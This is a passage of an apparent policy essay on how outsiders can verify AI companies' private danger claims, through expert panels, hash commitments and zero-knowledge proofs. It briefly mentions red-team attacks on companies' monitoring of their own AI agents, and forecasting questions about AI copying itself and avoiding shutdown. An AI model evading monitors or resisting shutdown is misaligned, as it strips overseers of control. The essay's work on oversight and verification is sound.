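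In one respect, though, a claim of danger is easier to review than a claim of safety. To show that sabotage risk was low, Anthropic had to argue that each of eight or nine routes to disaster was unlikely, and it could have missed others. Someone who says that a chatbot helps novices with a dangerous task only has to show it happening once, under fair conditions. A reviewer can ask to choose the novices and watch the trial. The reviewer would still have to judge whether success in the trial would lead to a catastrophe outside it, but much of the remaining disagreement would be about things people can discuss in public.

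METR has done some hands-on work of this kind for safety claims. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in which staff attacked a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. They found several new weaknesses each time. But in the November study, according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

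### Access that a company can refuse

All this access was voluntary, and a company can refuse it even to a government. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The newspaper's report led to questions for the prime minister in Parliament.

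The public would not normally learn about such a refusal from the government. When the opposition asked in January whether the institute received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests. So if the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something alarming or never had access.

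Later in September, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the four companies to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing or whether the law should require it.

On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. The company refused on December 4. Its head for the UK and Ireland wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She called METR's findings serious and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the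 same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but saying that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Anthropic's refusal to show MPs the evidence in confidence should count only fairly weakly against its claims, though such a refusal would normally count for more. Anthropic had already let METR read the evidence and broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it has no obvious reason to hide a file that contradicts them. It may also think a committee of politicians is more likely to leak. But MPs must decide whether to regulate Anthropic, and the refusal means they must rely on a reviewer that the company let in.

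New laws may reduce that dependence. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois act, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits do not start until 2028, a long wait given how fast AI is developing. An audit of a company's safety practices would also not necessarily test the company's warnings about AI in general.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. According to White's letter, Anthropic has begun to take voluntary steps in this direction. An evaluator inside the company could notice an experiment that never reached the official file, but working there every day might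 also make the evaluator more sympathetic to the people whose work they judge.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It can afford this because it has other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. So it depends on the companies much more for access than for money. A company could respond to a critical review by not inviting METR back, and METR's own account of the four-company exercise suggests that it felt this pressure.

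Reviewers paid from public funds could still feel pressure to soften their reports, because a company could respond to a harsh one by refusing the next visit. A law could prevent this by giving reviewers a right to enter, but much of the pressure would return if the company could still choose its reviewer and replace it every year.

The terms of publication have varied a good deal from one review to the next:

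| Review | What METR saw | Could the company block it? | What the company changed or removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist answers, one employee interview | It checked the text first, on an informal understanding that it would only protect secrets | Nothing |
| Sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes | METR reworded one objection |
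| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and private information | No, but it could leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Yes | No redactions |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | METR kept control of its conclusions | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The fourth row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed their terms before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected future terms to differ. But in September, Anthropic could still edit METR's summary of its tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final text, but readers see only the version both sides accepted.

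The table shows that Anthropic removed the most from the study where METR had the firmest control of its conclusions, probably because METR had also seen much more, including much that would interest a competitor. A skeptic would probably still prefer that arrangement, because a review with large, clearly marked gaps is more useful than a complete review of a document that the company wrote to be reviewed.

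METR also accepts limits on what its staff may say outside official reports. According to its policy, staff should not use private information when commenting on AI companies, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret. So if a company misdescribed METR's findings, an employee could correct it using only the published review.

Those rules protect the companies, and METR has taken other precautions. It gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on a project see their output. It still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A claimant can reasonably cite these incidents as a reason to limit how many outside organisations hold a dangerous file.

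That gives companies a reason to add a skeptic to an existing review team instead of sending the evidence to a second organisation. METR has secure systems and confidentiality training, and its test of OpenAI's monitoring paired one of its employees with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. For a claim of danger, skeptics could nominate the second person. The agreement would have to let that reviewer publish a separate opinion if the two disagree. It should also let the reviewer say which objections they dropped because of private information, and how much of their conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see.

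## Panels of experts behind closed doors

If METR let a skeptic join one of its review teams, the skeptic and a METR reviewer could read the same file and reach opposite conclusions. A larger panel brings more knowledge, but its verdict depends heavily on who its members are.

### How far experts disagree about the same file

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) measured this kind of disagreement in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They recruited 18 people experienced in judging whether biology research could be misused, and gave them short descriptions of four real student projects. Eight to eleven experts rated each project. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four points of a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as a comparison group of 49 students did.

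Two of the eight experts who assessed one project wanted to stop it altogether. American research institutions must use panels of at least five people for such reviews. Greene and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody with that view. The chance was 51% for another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop. Groups that start in agreement also tend to become more certain as they talk, so a panel without a dissenter is unlikely to produce one.

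Adding members helps only slowly. By the same arithmetic, a panel would need 11 randomly chosen members to bring the 24% below 5%, and 23 to do the same for the 51%. Every extra reader of a hazardous file adds some risk, so deliberately inviting a dissenter is better than enlarging the panel and hoping for one.

Real panels would probably disagree less than these experts did. The experts worked alone, could not question the students, and judged projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous.

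The choice of members also changes what a vote means. Suppose six panelists read the file from the company that says its model could help start a pandemic, and they vote four to two that the danger is real. The table uses the invented probabilities from earlier for friendly and hostile reviewers, and starts from the 9.5% that the company's warning produced.

| Panel | Who agrees with the company | Skeptic's new estimate |
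| --- | --- | --- |
| Six friendly reviewers | Four of the six | 3% |
| Three friendly, three hostile | All three friendly reviewers and one hostile one | 22% |
| Six hostile reviewers | Four of the six | 97% |

These figures assume that the six reviewers err independently. People who read the same file and discuss it will share some mistakes, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, it is a bad sign for the company's claim if two reviewers friendly to the company decline to endorse it, and a very good sign if four of the company's critics are persuaded. Someone who hears only that the vote was four to two can't tell which of these happened.

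### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and public health experts, to read two unpublished papers. The papers described how two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. The government worried that the papers might help someone cause a pandemic.

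The board spent hundreds of hours on the papers, all in closed meetings, according to *H5N1* by Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who was a member. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, said in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-535* that in November the members unanimously opposed publishing the papers as they stood and, by a split vote, recommended redacted versions. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but the government accepted its advice.

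Other experts disagreed, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. The authors revised their papers, and the board met again behind closed doors on March 29 and 30. Members questioned the authors, heard unpublished data about the virus and received a classified security briefing. They then reversed their advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific corrections.

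The 18 voting members had the same manuscript but disagreed about what a reader could do with it. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not let anyone misuse the research in the near term, while the minority called it "immediately and directly enabling". The majority also expected the findings to help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, but the minority thought the agencies were too poorly equipped to use them soon.

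It is hard to tell why the board reversed itself, because several things changed at once. The authors had clarified their results. Keim said the classified briefing gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably do political harm. Redaction had also proved difficult in practice. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to pass the missing details to people who needed them. According to Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between full publication and none.

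The 12 votes are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the board thought the paper was. A member could have supported redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their mind about the danger. Keim told the senators that most of those who voted to publish were still troubled by the research.

### Who chose the speakers

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to NIH in April that officials had designed the agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". His letter leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out his complaints. Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News. He objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them, and that nobody who tracked the virus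 in the field spoke. He called the security briefing "useless" because it left out some of the people who might misuse the papers, such as scientists working without proper precautions. He added that he did not suspect a sinister motive.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes how Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, rejected this point by point. She said her office had sent members a draft agenda a week before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. She also said that two officials had represented the people who track and control the virus, and that many members had found the briefing "thorough and helpful". According to Patterson, Osterholm had never suggested any experts to her office, but he said he had recommended several.

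An old email could settle who suggested which experts. No outsider could judge the argument over the briefing, since Patterson was not allowed to discuss its contents. But however fairly she behaved, NIH had a conflict of interest, because it had paid for the research and organised the meeting that reviewed it. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later proposed replacing the board with a commission that would have its own staff and budget and set its own agenda. Under that proposal, an agency that had funded the research would have only a limited part in the discussion.

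Osterholm complained mostly about what the members heard, not about who they were. Keim had praised the board as independent because its members came from outside the small field of influenza research, but whoever picks the speakers can still steer an independent panel.

The public could check more than is usual in a secret review. The board published its vote and both sides' reasons, and people could compare these with the papers once the journals printed them. The letters were harder to get. Osterholm's became public only through a leak, and NIH refused to give journalists Patterson's reply until after it had sent a copy to Congress. Although the board had published the tally, 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) misreported the vote as 18 to six, probably because 18 members voted in total. Ehrlich recalls that inaccurate leaks and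 reports damaged the board's credibility, and that its promise of secrecy kept members from correcting them.

### Team B

The flu board's critics wanted reviewers with no stake in the result. In 1976 the US government did the opposite and gave classified intelligence to people who already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. Outsiders with that view had demanded to see the intelligence behind the CIA's estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. CIA director William Colby had turned down a similar proposal because he doubted that an improvised group could do better than the intelligence agencies' own analysts, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

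The outsiders became known as Team B, and the CIA's analysts as Team A. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, led the group that examined Soviet objectives. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes its members as people "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat". They concluded that the threat was greater than the CIA had said, and that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

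Much of this turned out to be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who reviewed the largely declassified records and concluded that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms had proved mistaken. The team had also predicted a rapid military build-up because it believed the Soviet economy was large and growing. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and the leadership did not think it could either. Former officials may remember their views as more sensible than they were, but the interviews fit Garthoff's conclusion. They also suggest that Team A had misunderstood Soviet thinking, so the CIA did need critics.

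The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B, arguing that the CIA had fallen into bad habits, such as looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation, and that some of those habits persist. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* did not try to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union. The committee thought outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid technical criticisms, but that the exercise was less useful because the group on Soviet objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum" of opinion.

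Team B had access to the claimant's secret evidence and a strong motive to find faults in it, which is what many AI skeptics want. But its members looked for faults mainly in one direction, and anyone who knew their earlier views could have guessed their conclusion. A panel made up entirely of people who doubt AI dangers, or entirely of people who fear them, would have the same weakness. If a panel includes reviewers who oppose the claimant, it also needs someone who disagrees with those reviewers.

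### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Putting both sides on one panel doesn't mean they will come to agree. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration. FRI published the results in March 2024.

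Nine of the eleven skeptical participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

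| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The discussion had even less effect than the small changes suggest, since many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they heard in it. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the two groups well either, because each could summarise the other's arguments.

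FRI also asked the participants to find questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But FRI calculated that even one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

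The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed greatly on how fast change would come. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument.

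The researchers chose people because they disagreed with each other, so we can infer little about experts in general from the gap. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### What later studies add

AI has improved greatly since 2023, and some forecasts have moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how important the same 264 people thought AI would be by 2040 when asked twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Public progress in AI is a plausible reason. But the question was about importance, not catastrophe, and the two groups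 in 2023 had also agreed that powerful AI was coming.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and both underestimated progress in AI. This record gives a panel's organisers no good reason to favour one group and exclude the other.

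Some of the disagreement could come from unequal knowledge. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried. But people who are already worried are more likely to study those concepts, and ignorance is a poor explanation for the views of skeptics who had spent 80 hours on the subject. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on a popular podcast, found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, not moral values. If so, evidence could in principle change minds, although weeks of discussion in 2023 changed very few.

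### Would the hidden file settle it?

The participants in FRI's project were not arguing about any company's secret files, yet their risk estimates still ended up differing by a factor of more than 150. Hidden evidence may therefore not be the main reason people disagree about AI risk. If so, opening every company's files would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

Both sides can also find a file persuasive without moving closer to agreement. Suppose its evidence is seven times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the same strength as a hostile reviewer's endorsement in the earlier example. A skeptic who starts at 0.12% should move to about 0.8%, and a worried expert who starts at 20% should move to about 64%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 63 percentage points. Bringing the skeptic up to just 20% would require evidence about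 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

The study cannot show how its participants would have reacted to evidence they never saw. The skeptics said theoretical arguments rarely changed their views but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would, and a company's private files might contain such demonstrations. Participants were also estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe over most of a century. A private threat model usually contains a narrower claim, such as that a chatbot helps novices with a dangerous task, and people who disagree about existential risk might well agree about that claim.

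### Rules for a panel on a private threat model

People who have argued publicly that AI dangers are real should nominate half the members of a panel on a private AI threat model, and people who have publicly doubted such dangers should nominate the other half. Each side's nominees should include at least one specialist with no stake in the result, which Osterholm thought the flu meeting lacked. A chair whom both sides accept could run the meetings without voting. Equal numbers may produce a tie, but the panel doesn't have to pick a winner. If the members split exactly according to who nominated them, outsiders learn that the withheld evidence didn't change anyone's side.

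The company should not control what the members hear. The panel needs its own staff and budget, as Ehrlich proposed, and each camp should be able to call the same number of witnesses. If the skeptics have appointed a special advocate, the advocate could question the company's staff in front of the panel.

Before anyone opens the file, the members should agree on a question they can answer from it. "Does this chatbot at least double a novice's chance of completing this task, compared with a search engine?" is much better than "Could AI cause a catastrophe?", which would only restart the argument of 2023. The members should also vote separately on whether the claim is true and what to do about it. The flu board held a single vote, on publication, which left outsiders guessing what its members thought of the danger.

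The skeptics should write down in advance which results would change their minds, as when they brief a special advocate. The worried members should likewise write down a result that would lower their estimate. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot study of how AI might speed up its own development. Both experts and superforecasters said they would learn little from AI beating humans at a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it. They thought success at month-long projects would be more informative. A panel should drop any test whose result everyone expects. If a nominee can't name a result that would change their mind, the chair should ask for a different nominee.

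Greene and colleagues recommend that members think privately and then share their first judgments in full before any discussion, so that confident or senior people don't sway the rest. The panel could record each member's estimate before they read the file, after they read it alone and after the discussion. If the estimates change most during the discussion, persuasive colleagues may have had more influence than the evidence.

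Afterwards the panel should publish how many members from each camp voted each way, and a dissent that the dissenters write themselves. The company could ask for hazardous details to be cut, but the chair should decide. The six dissenters on the flu board explained, without repeating the method, that they thought the paper would help someone misuse the research soon.

If the file is too weak to settle the question, the two camps could design a new test together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in joint studies with their scientific opponents. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These scholars may be unusually open-minded,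 since all their projects were finished or nearly so. But they mostly thought the research was better than their usual work, partly because they had to agree at the start on what a good study would look like. An AI panel could likewise agree in advance on a test that uses a fresh group of novices and a harmless version of the task. If the company refused to allow the test, the panel could say so in its report.

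## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Even a well-chosen panel has to read the file, and every reader adds some risk of a leak. Cryptographers have found ways to prove certain facts about a secret without showing it to anybody. Skeptics could use these methods to check a claim directly, even if the company would never let them see the evidence, but the methods work only for claims of certain forms.

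### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the document, or to find a second document with the same code. Someone who publishes the code has therefore committed to the document without revealing it.

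Suppose the company in the village baking example writes down its method, "Open the oven door for 20 seconds, 12 minutes into baking", and publishes only the code computed from that sentence. A year later, after the village has fitted locks to its ovens, the company publishes the sentence itself. Anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company hasn't changed a word.

A saboteur might break this seal by guessing the sentence. Someone who suspects that the trick involves the oven door, and guesses the wording, can try every duration up to 60 seconds with every minute up to 30. A computer can check all 1,800 of these sentences in well under a second. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the sentence before computing the code, so that the saboteur would have to guess the number too. It should then reveal the number along with the sentence.

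The code shows only that the company had this exact text by the time it published the code. The trick might still not work, or might ruin one cake in a thousand. When Anthropic published hashes of software flaws in April 2026, it conceded in a footnote that the files behind them "could be empty".

### What skeptics could check about Mythos

Those hashes appeared in a post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, on the day Anthropic announced the model. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so the post described only a few. It gave 15 hashes for others, with a promise to publish each hashed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw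 to the affected party.

Skeptics had little other evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic said that its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But it didn't give the false alarm rate in Mythos's unfiltered output, which matters because a model that flags thousands of harmless lines of code is much less useful to an attacker.

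In May the company opened a public ledger of hash commitments with running totals. The totals cover Mythos and other Claude models. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger held 7,349 commitments, and the totals were:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Claude models suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
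| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched it | 629 |

A skeptic can check far more of this now than was possible in April. The 629 patches are the best evidence, because maintainers have little reason to fix a flaw that isn't there. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, it normally publishes the full document behind the hash, so anyone can check whether the flaw is real and whether the company has changed its account. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists each document's contents. The list doesn't mention a random number, but it includes several fields of technical detail that would be very hard to guess.

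The ledger covers open-source software, so it can't settle what Mythos did to classified government systems.

### What the ledger leaves out

The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but that doesn't answer Schneier and Lie, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious and the firms have not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic sent some of those straight to maintainers, but the totals don't show how many the maintainers judged to be real. The share of all candidates that are real could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 31,590 are, to 99%, if all of them are.

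Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort. It could publish a hash of every candidate flaw, then use a public lottery drawn afterwards to choose 200 for the firms to review. Their findings would give the share of candidates that are real to within about seven percentage points, and Anthropic could not have influenced which ones were chosen.

"Confirmed" is also a generous category, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports itself without having the firms check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings.

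Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has audited the ledger twice. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found in June that ten flaws were still unrevealed after Anthropic's 90-day limit, though its policy allows extensions. The one officially numbered flaw that the April announcement had credited to Mythos was missing from the ledger in June but was listed by November.

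His second audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, came nearly five months after the announcement. By then Anthropic had marked 245 commitments as withdrawn and 202 as fixed, though it claimed 421 patches on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The outside firms mostly agree with Claude's ratings, so a skeptic who relied on the firms alone would have missed this gap.

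Withdrawals are a weak point in any ledger of this kind. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only a crossed-out hash and a date. They can't tell whether the flaw duplicated a known one, Anthropic edited the document and gave it a new hash, or the claim was a mistake that the company would rather not show. Anthropic does keep the crossed-out entries, so people can at least count them, and in November it lowered three of its own totals after finding duplicates.

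The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a skeptic should trust only a date that someone outside recorded. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, happened to make such a record of the headline count, 1,596 reported flaws, by copying it to a public mailing list the day after the launch. Anyone who wants to hold a claimant to a hash can post the hash publicly in the same way.

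### Proving something about a secret

Outsiders learn nothing about a document's contents from a commitment until someone opens the commitment. With a zero-knowledge proof, they can verify a fact about the contents even if the document stays secret permanently.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, randomly chosen number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those. If the two totals match, the bags held equal numbers. Bob learns almost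 nothing about how many marbles were in the bags because he never knew how many were in the last two buckets before Alice added them.

Alice could cheat by making one pair unequal, but Bob would catch her unless he happened to leave that pair until last. She has one chance in ten of getting away with it, and one in a thousand if Bob makes her do the whole thing three times.

The three researchers wanted to help arms inspectors, who need to know that a warhead awaiting dismantling is genuine but aren't allowed to see its design. In their scheme, two sets of detectors start with identical random counts, like the buckets. Neutrons pass through a reference warhead into one set and through the warhead under inspection into the other. If the warheads match, the final counts also match and still look random. In simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The researchers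 published a fuller version in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which a Princeton team compared real objects this way.

The inspector still has to know that the reference warhead is genuine, and the protocol can't establish that.

### Google's hidden circuit

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about a future danger. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, secure websites and much else. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one. Google's researchers had found a way for such a computer to break the cryptography with about a twentieth as many physical qubits (its basic units) as previously estimated.

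Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that publishing the method could give criminals a roadmap. But an unsupported alarming claim could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, which is itself a kind of attack. Google therefore kept the method secret and published a proof that it had one.

The secret is a circuit, which is a list of operations for a quantum computer. It performs the most expensive step of the attack, adding two points on a curve. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues describe a public checking program that takes the circuit as its secret input and does four things:

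1. It computes a hash of the circuit and publishes it.
2. It uses the circuit's own text to generate 9,024 random additions.
3. It simulates the circuit on each addition and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the circuit's resources and stops if they exceed a stated limit.

Google ran this program inside software that produces a short proof that the program finished without an error. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. Google did this for two circuits. One used at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits, each made of many physical qubits, and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The other used more qubits but fewer gates.

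Generating the tests from the circuit's text kept Google from choosing easy ones. Google could still have tried many faulty circuits until one passed by luck, so the number of tests matters. A circuit that gives wrong answers 1% of the time would pass 100 random tests 37% of the time. Its chance of passing 9,024 is about one in 10<sup>39</sup>, which is too small for retrying to help. The attack tolerates an error rate of 1%, so Google did not need to prove that the circuit is always right.

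The proof covers only that one step of the attack. A reader can estimate the gate count for the whole attack using published arithmetic. The 28 additions and some table lookups come to about 81 million gates, which is under the 90 million that Google announced. Google's warning that a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes also depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and the proof doesn't cover those assumptions.

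### A forged proof

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which passed Google's check and seemed to describe a far better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had found bugs in the checking program, not made a breakthrough in quantum computing. One bug let a circuit's Toffoli gates go uncounted, and another let the circuit do things that no quantum computer can do. The circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates.

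Google fixed the program and updated its proof, and the circuits did not change. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the bug in the note on their revised version. The cryptography had worked as intended, correctly proving that the program ran to the end, but the program was faulty.

Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. This limits how much a proof can persuade a skeptic. Suppose the skeptic thinks an undiscovered bug would give a false claim a valid-looking proof one time in 50, even though the theoretical chance that a bad circuit passes is negligible. The likelihood ratio is then at most 50, which would raise an initial estimate of 5% to about 72%. That is still much stronger evidence than the hostile reviewer's endorsement in the earlier example, though it applies only to the exact statement that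 the program checks.

Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. A claimant who also keeps the checking program secret is asking for much more trust.

### How long the secret lasted

Google's method stayed secret for about two months. Schrottenloher (2026) then published a design, along with the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The design uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. This confirms Google's claim better than the proof did, because anyone can now examine a circuit that does roughly what Google said was possible.

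Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method, congratulated Schrottenloher the day the paper came out. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that his team hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the proof, they had published the key trick in a paper on a different problem, and Schrottenloher connected the two. Gidney now thinks they "should just publish openly".

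He gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. The first two are what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and the *Progressive* case showed the same effect.

Outsiders soon improved on Google's result. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved one another's circuits on a public leaderboard. By late July, the best entry had halved Google's figure for the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. The contest's task was slightly easier than the full attack. A version adapted to the full attack scored about a third below Google's, although the two teams counted resources differently.

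If a claimant proves that a short, cheap and dangerous biological method exists, the proof might start a similar open race to find it, which would be a disaster.

### What a program can't check

Google's approach worked because a program can check whether a circuit adds correctly. A program can also check some claims about AI. For example, a company might prove that its model had written an attack that takes over a certain piece of software, without publishing the attack. Babbush and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proposed such proofs for software flaws, but had apparently tried them only on flaws that were already known.

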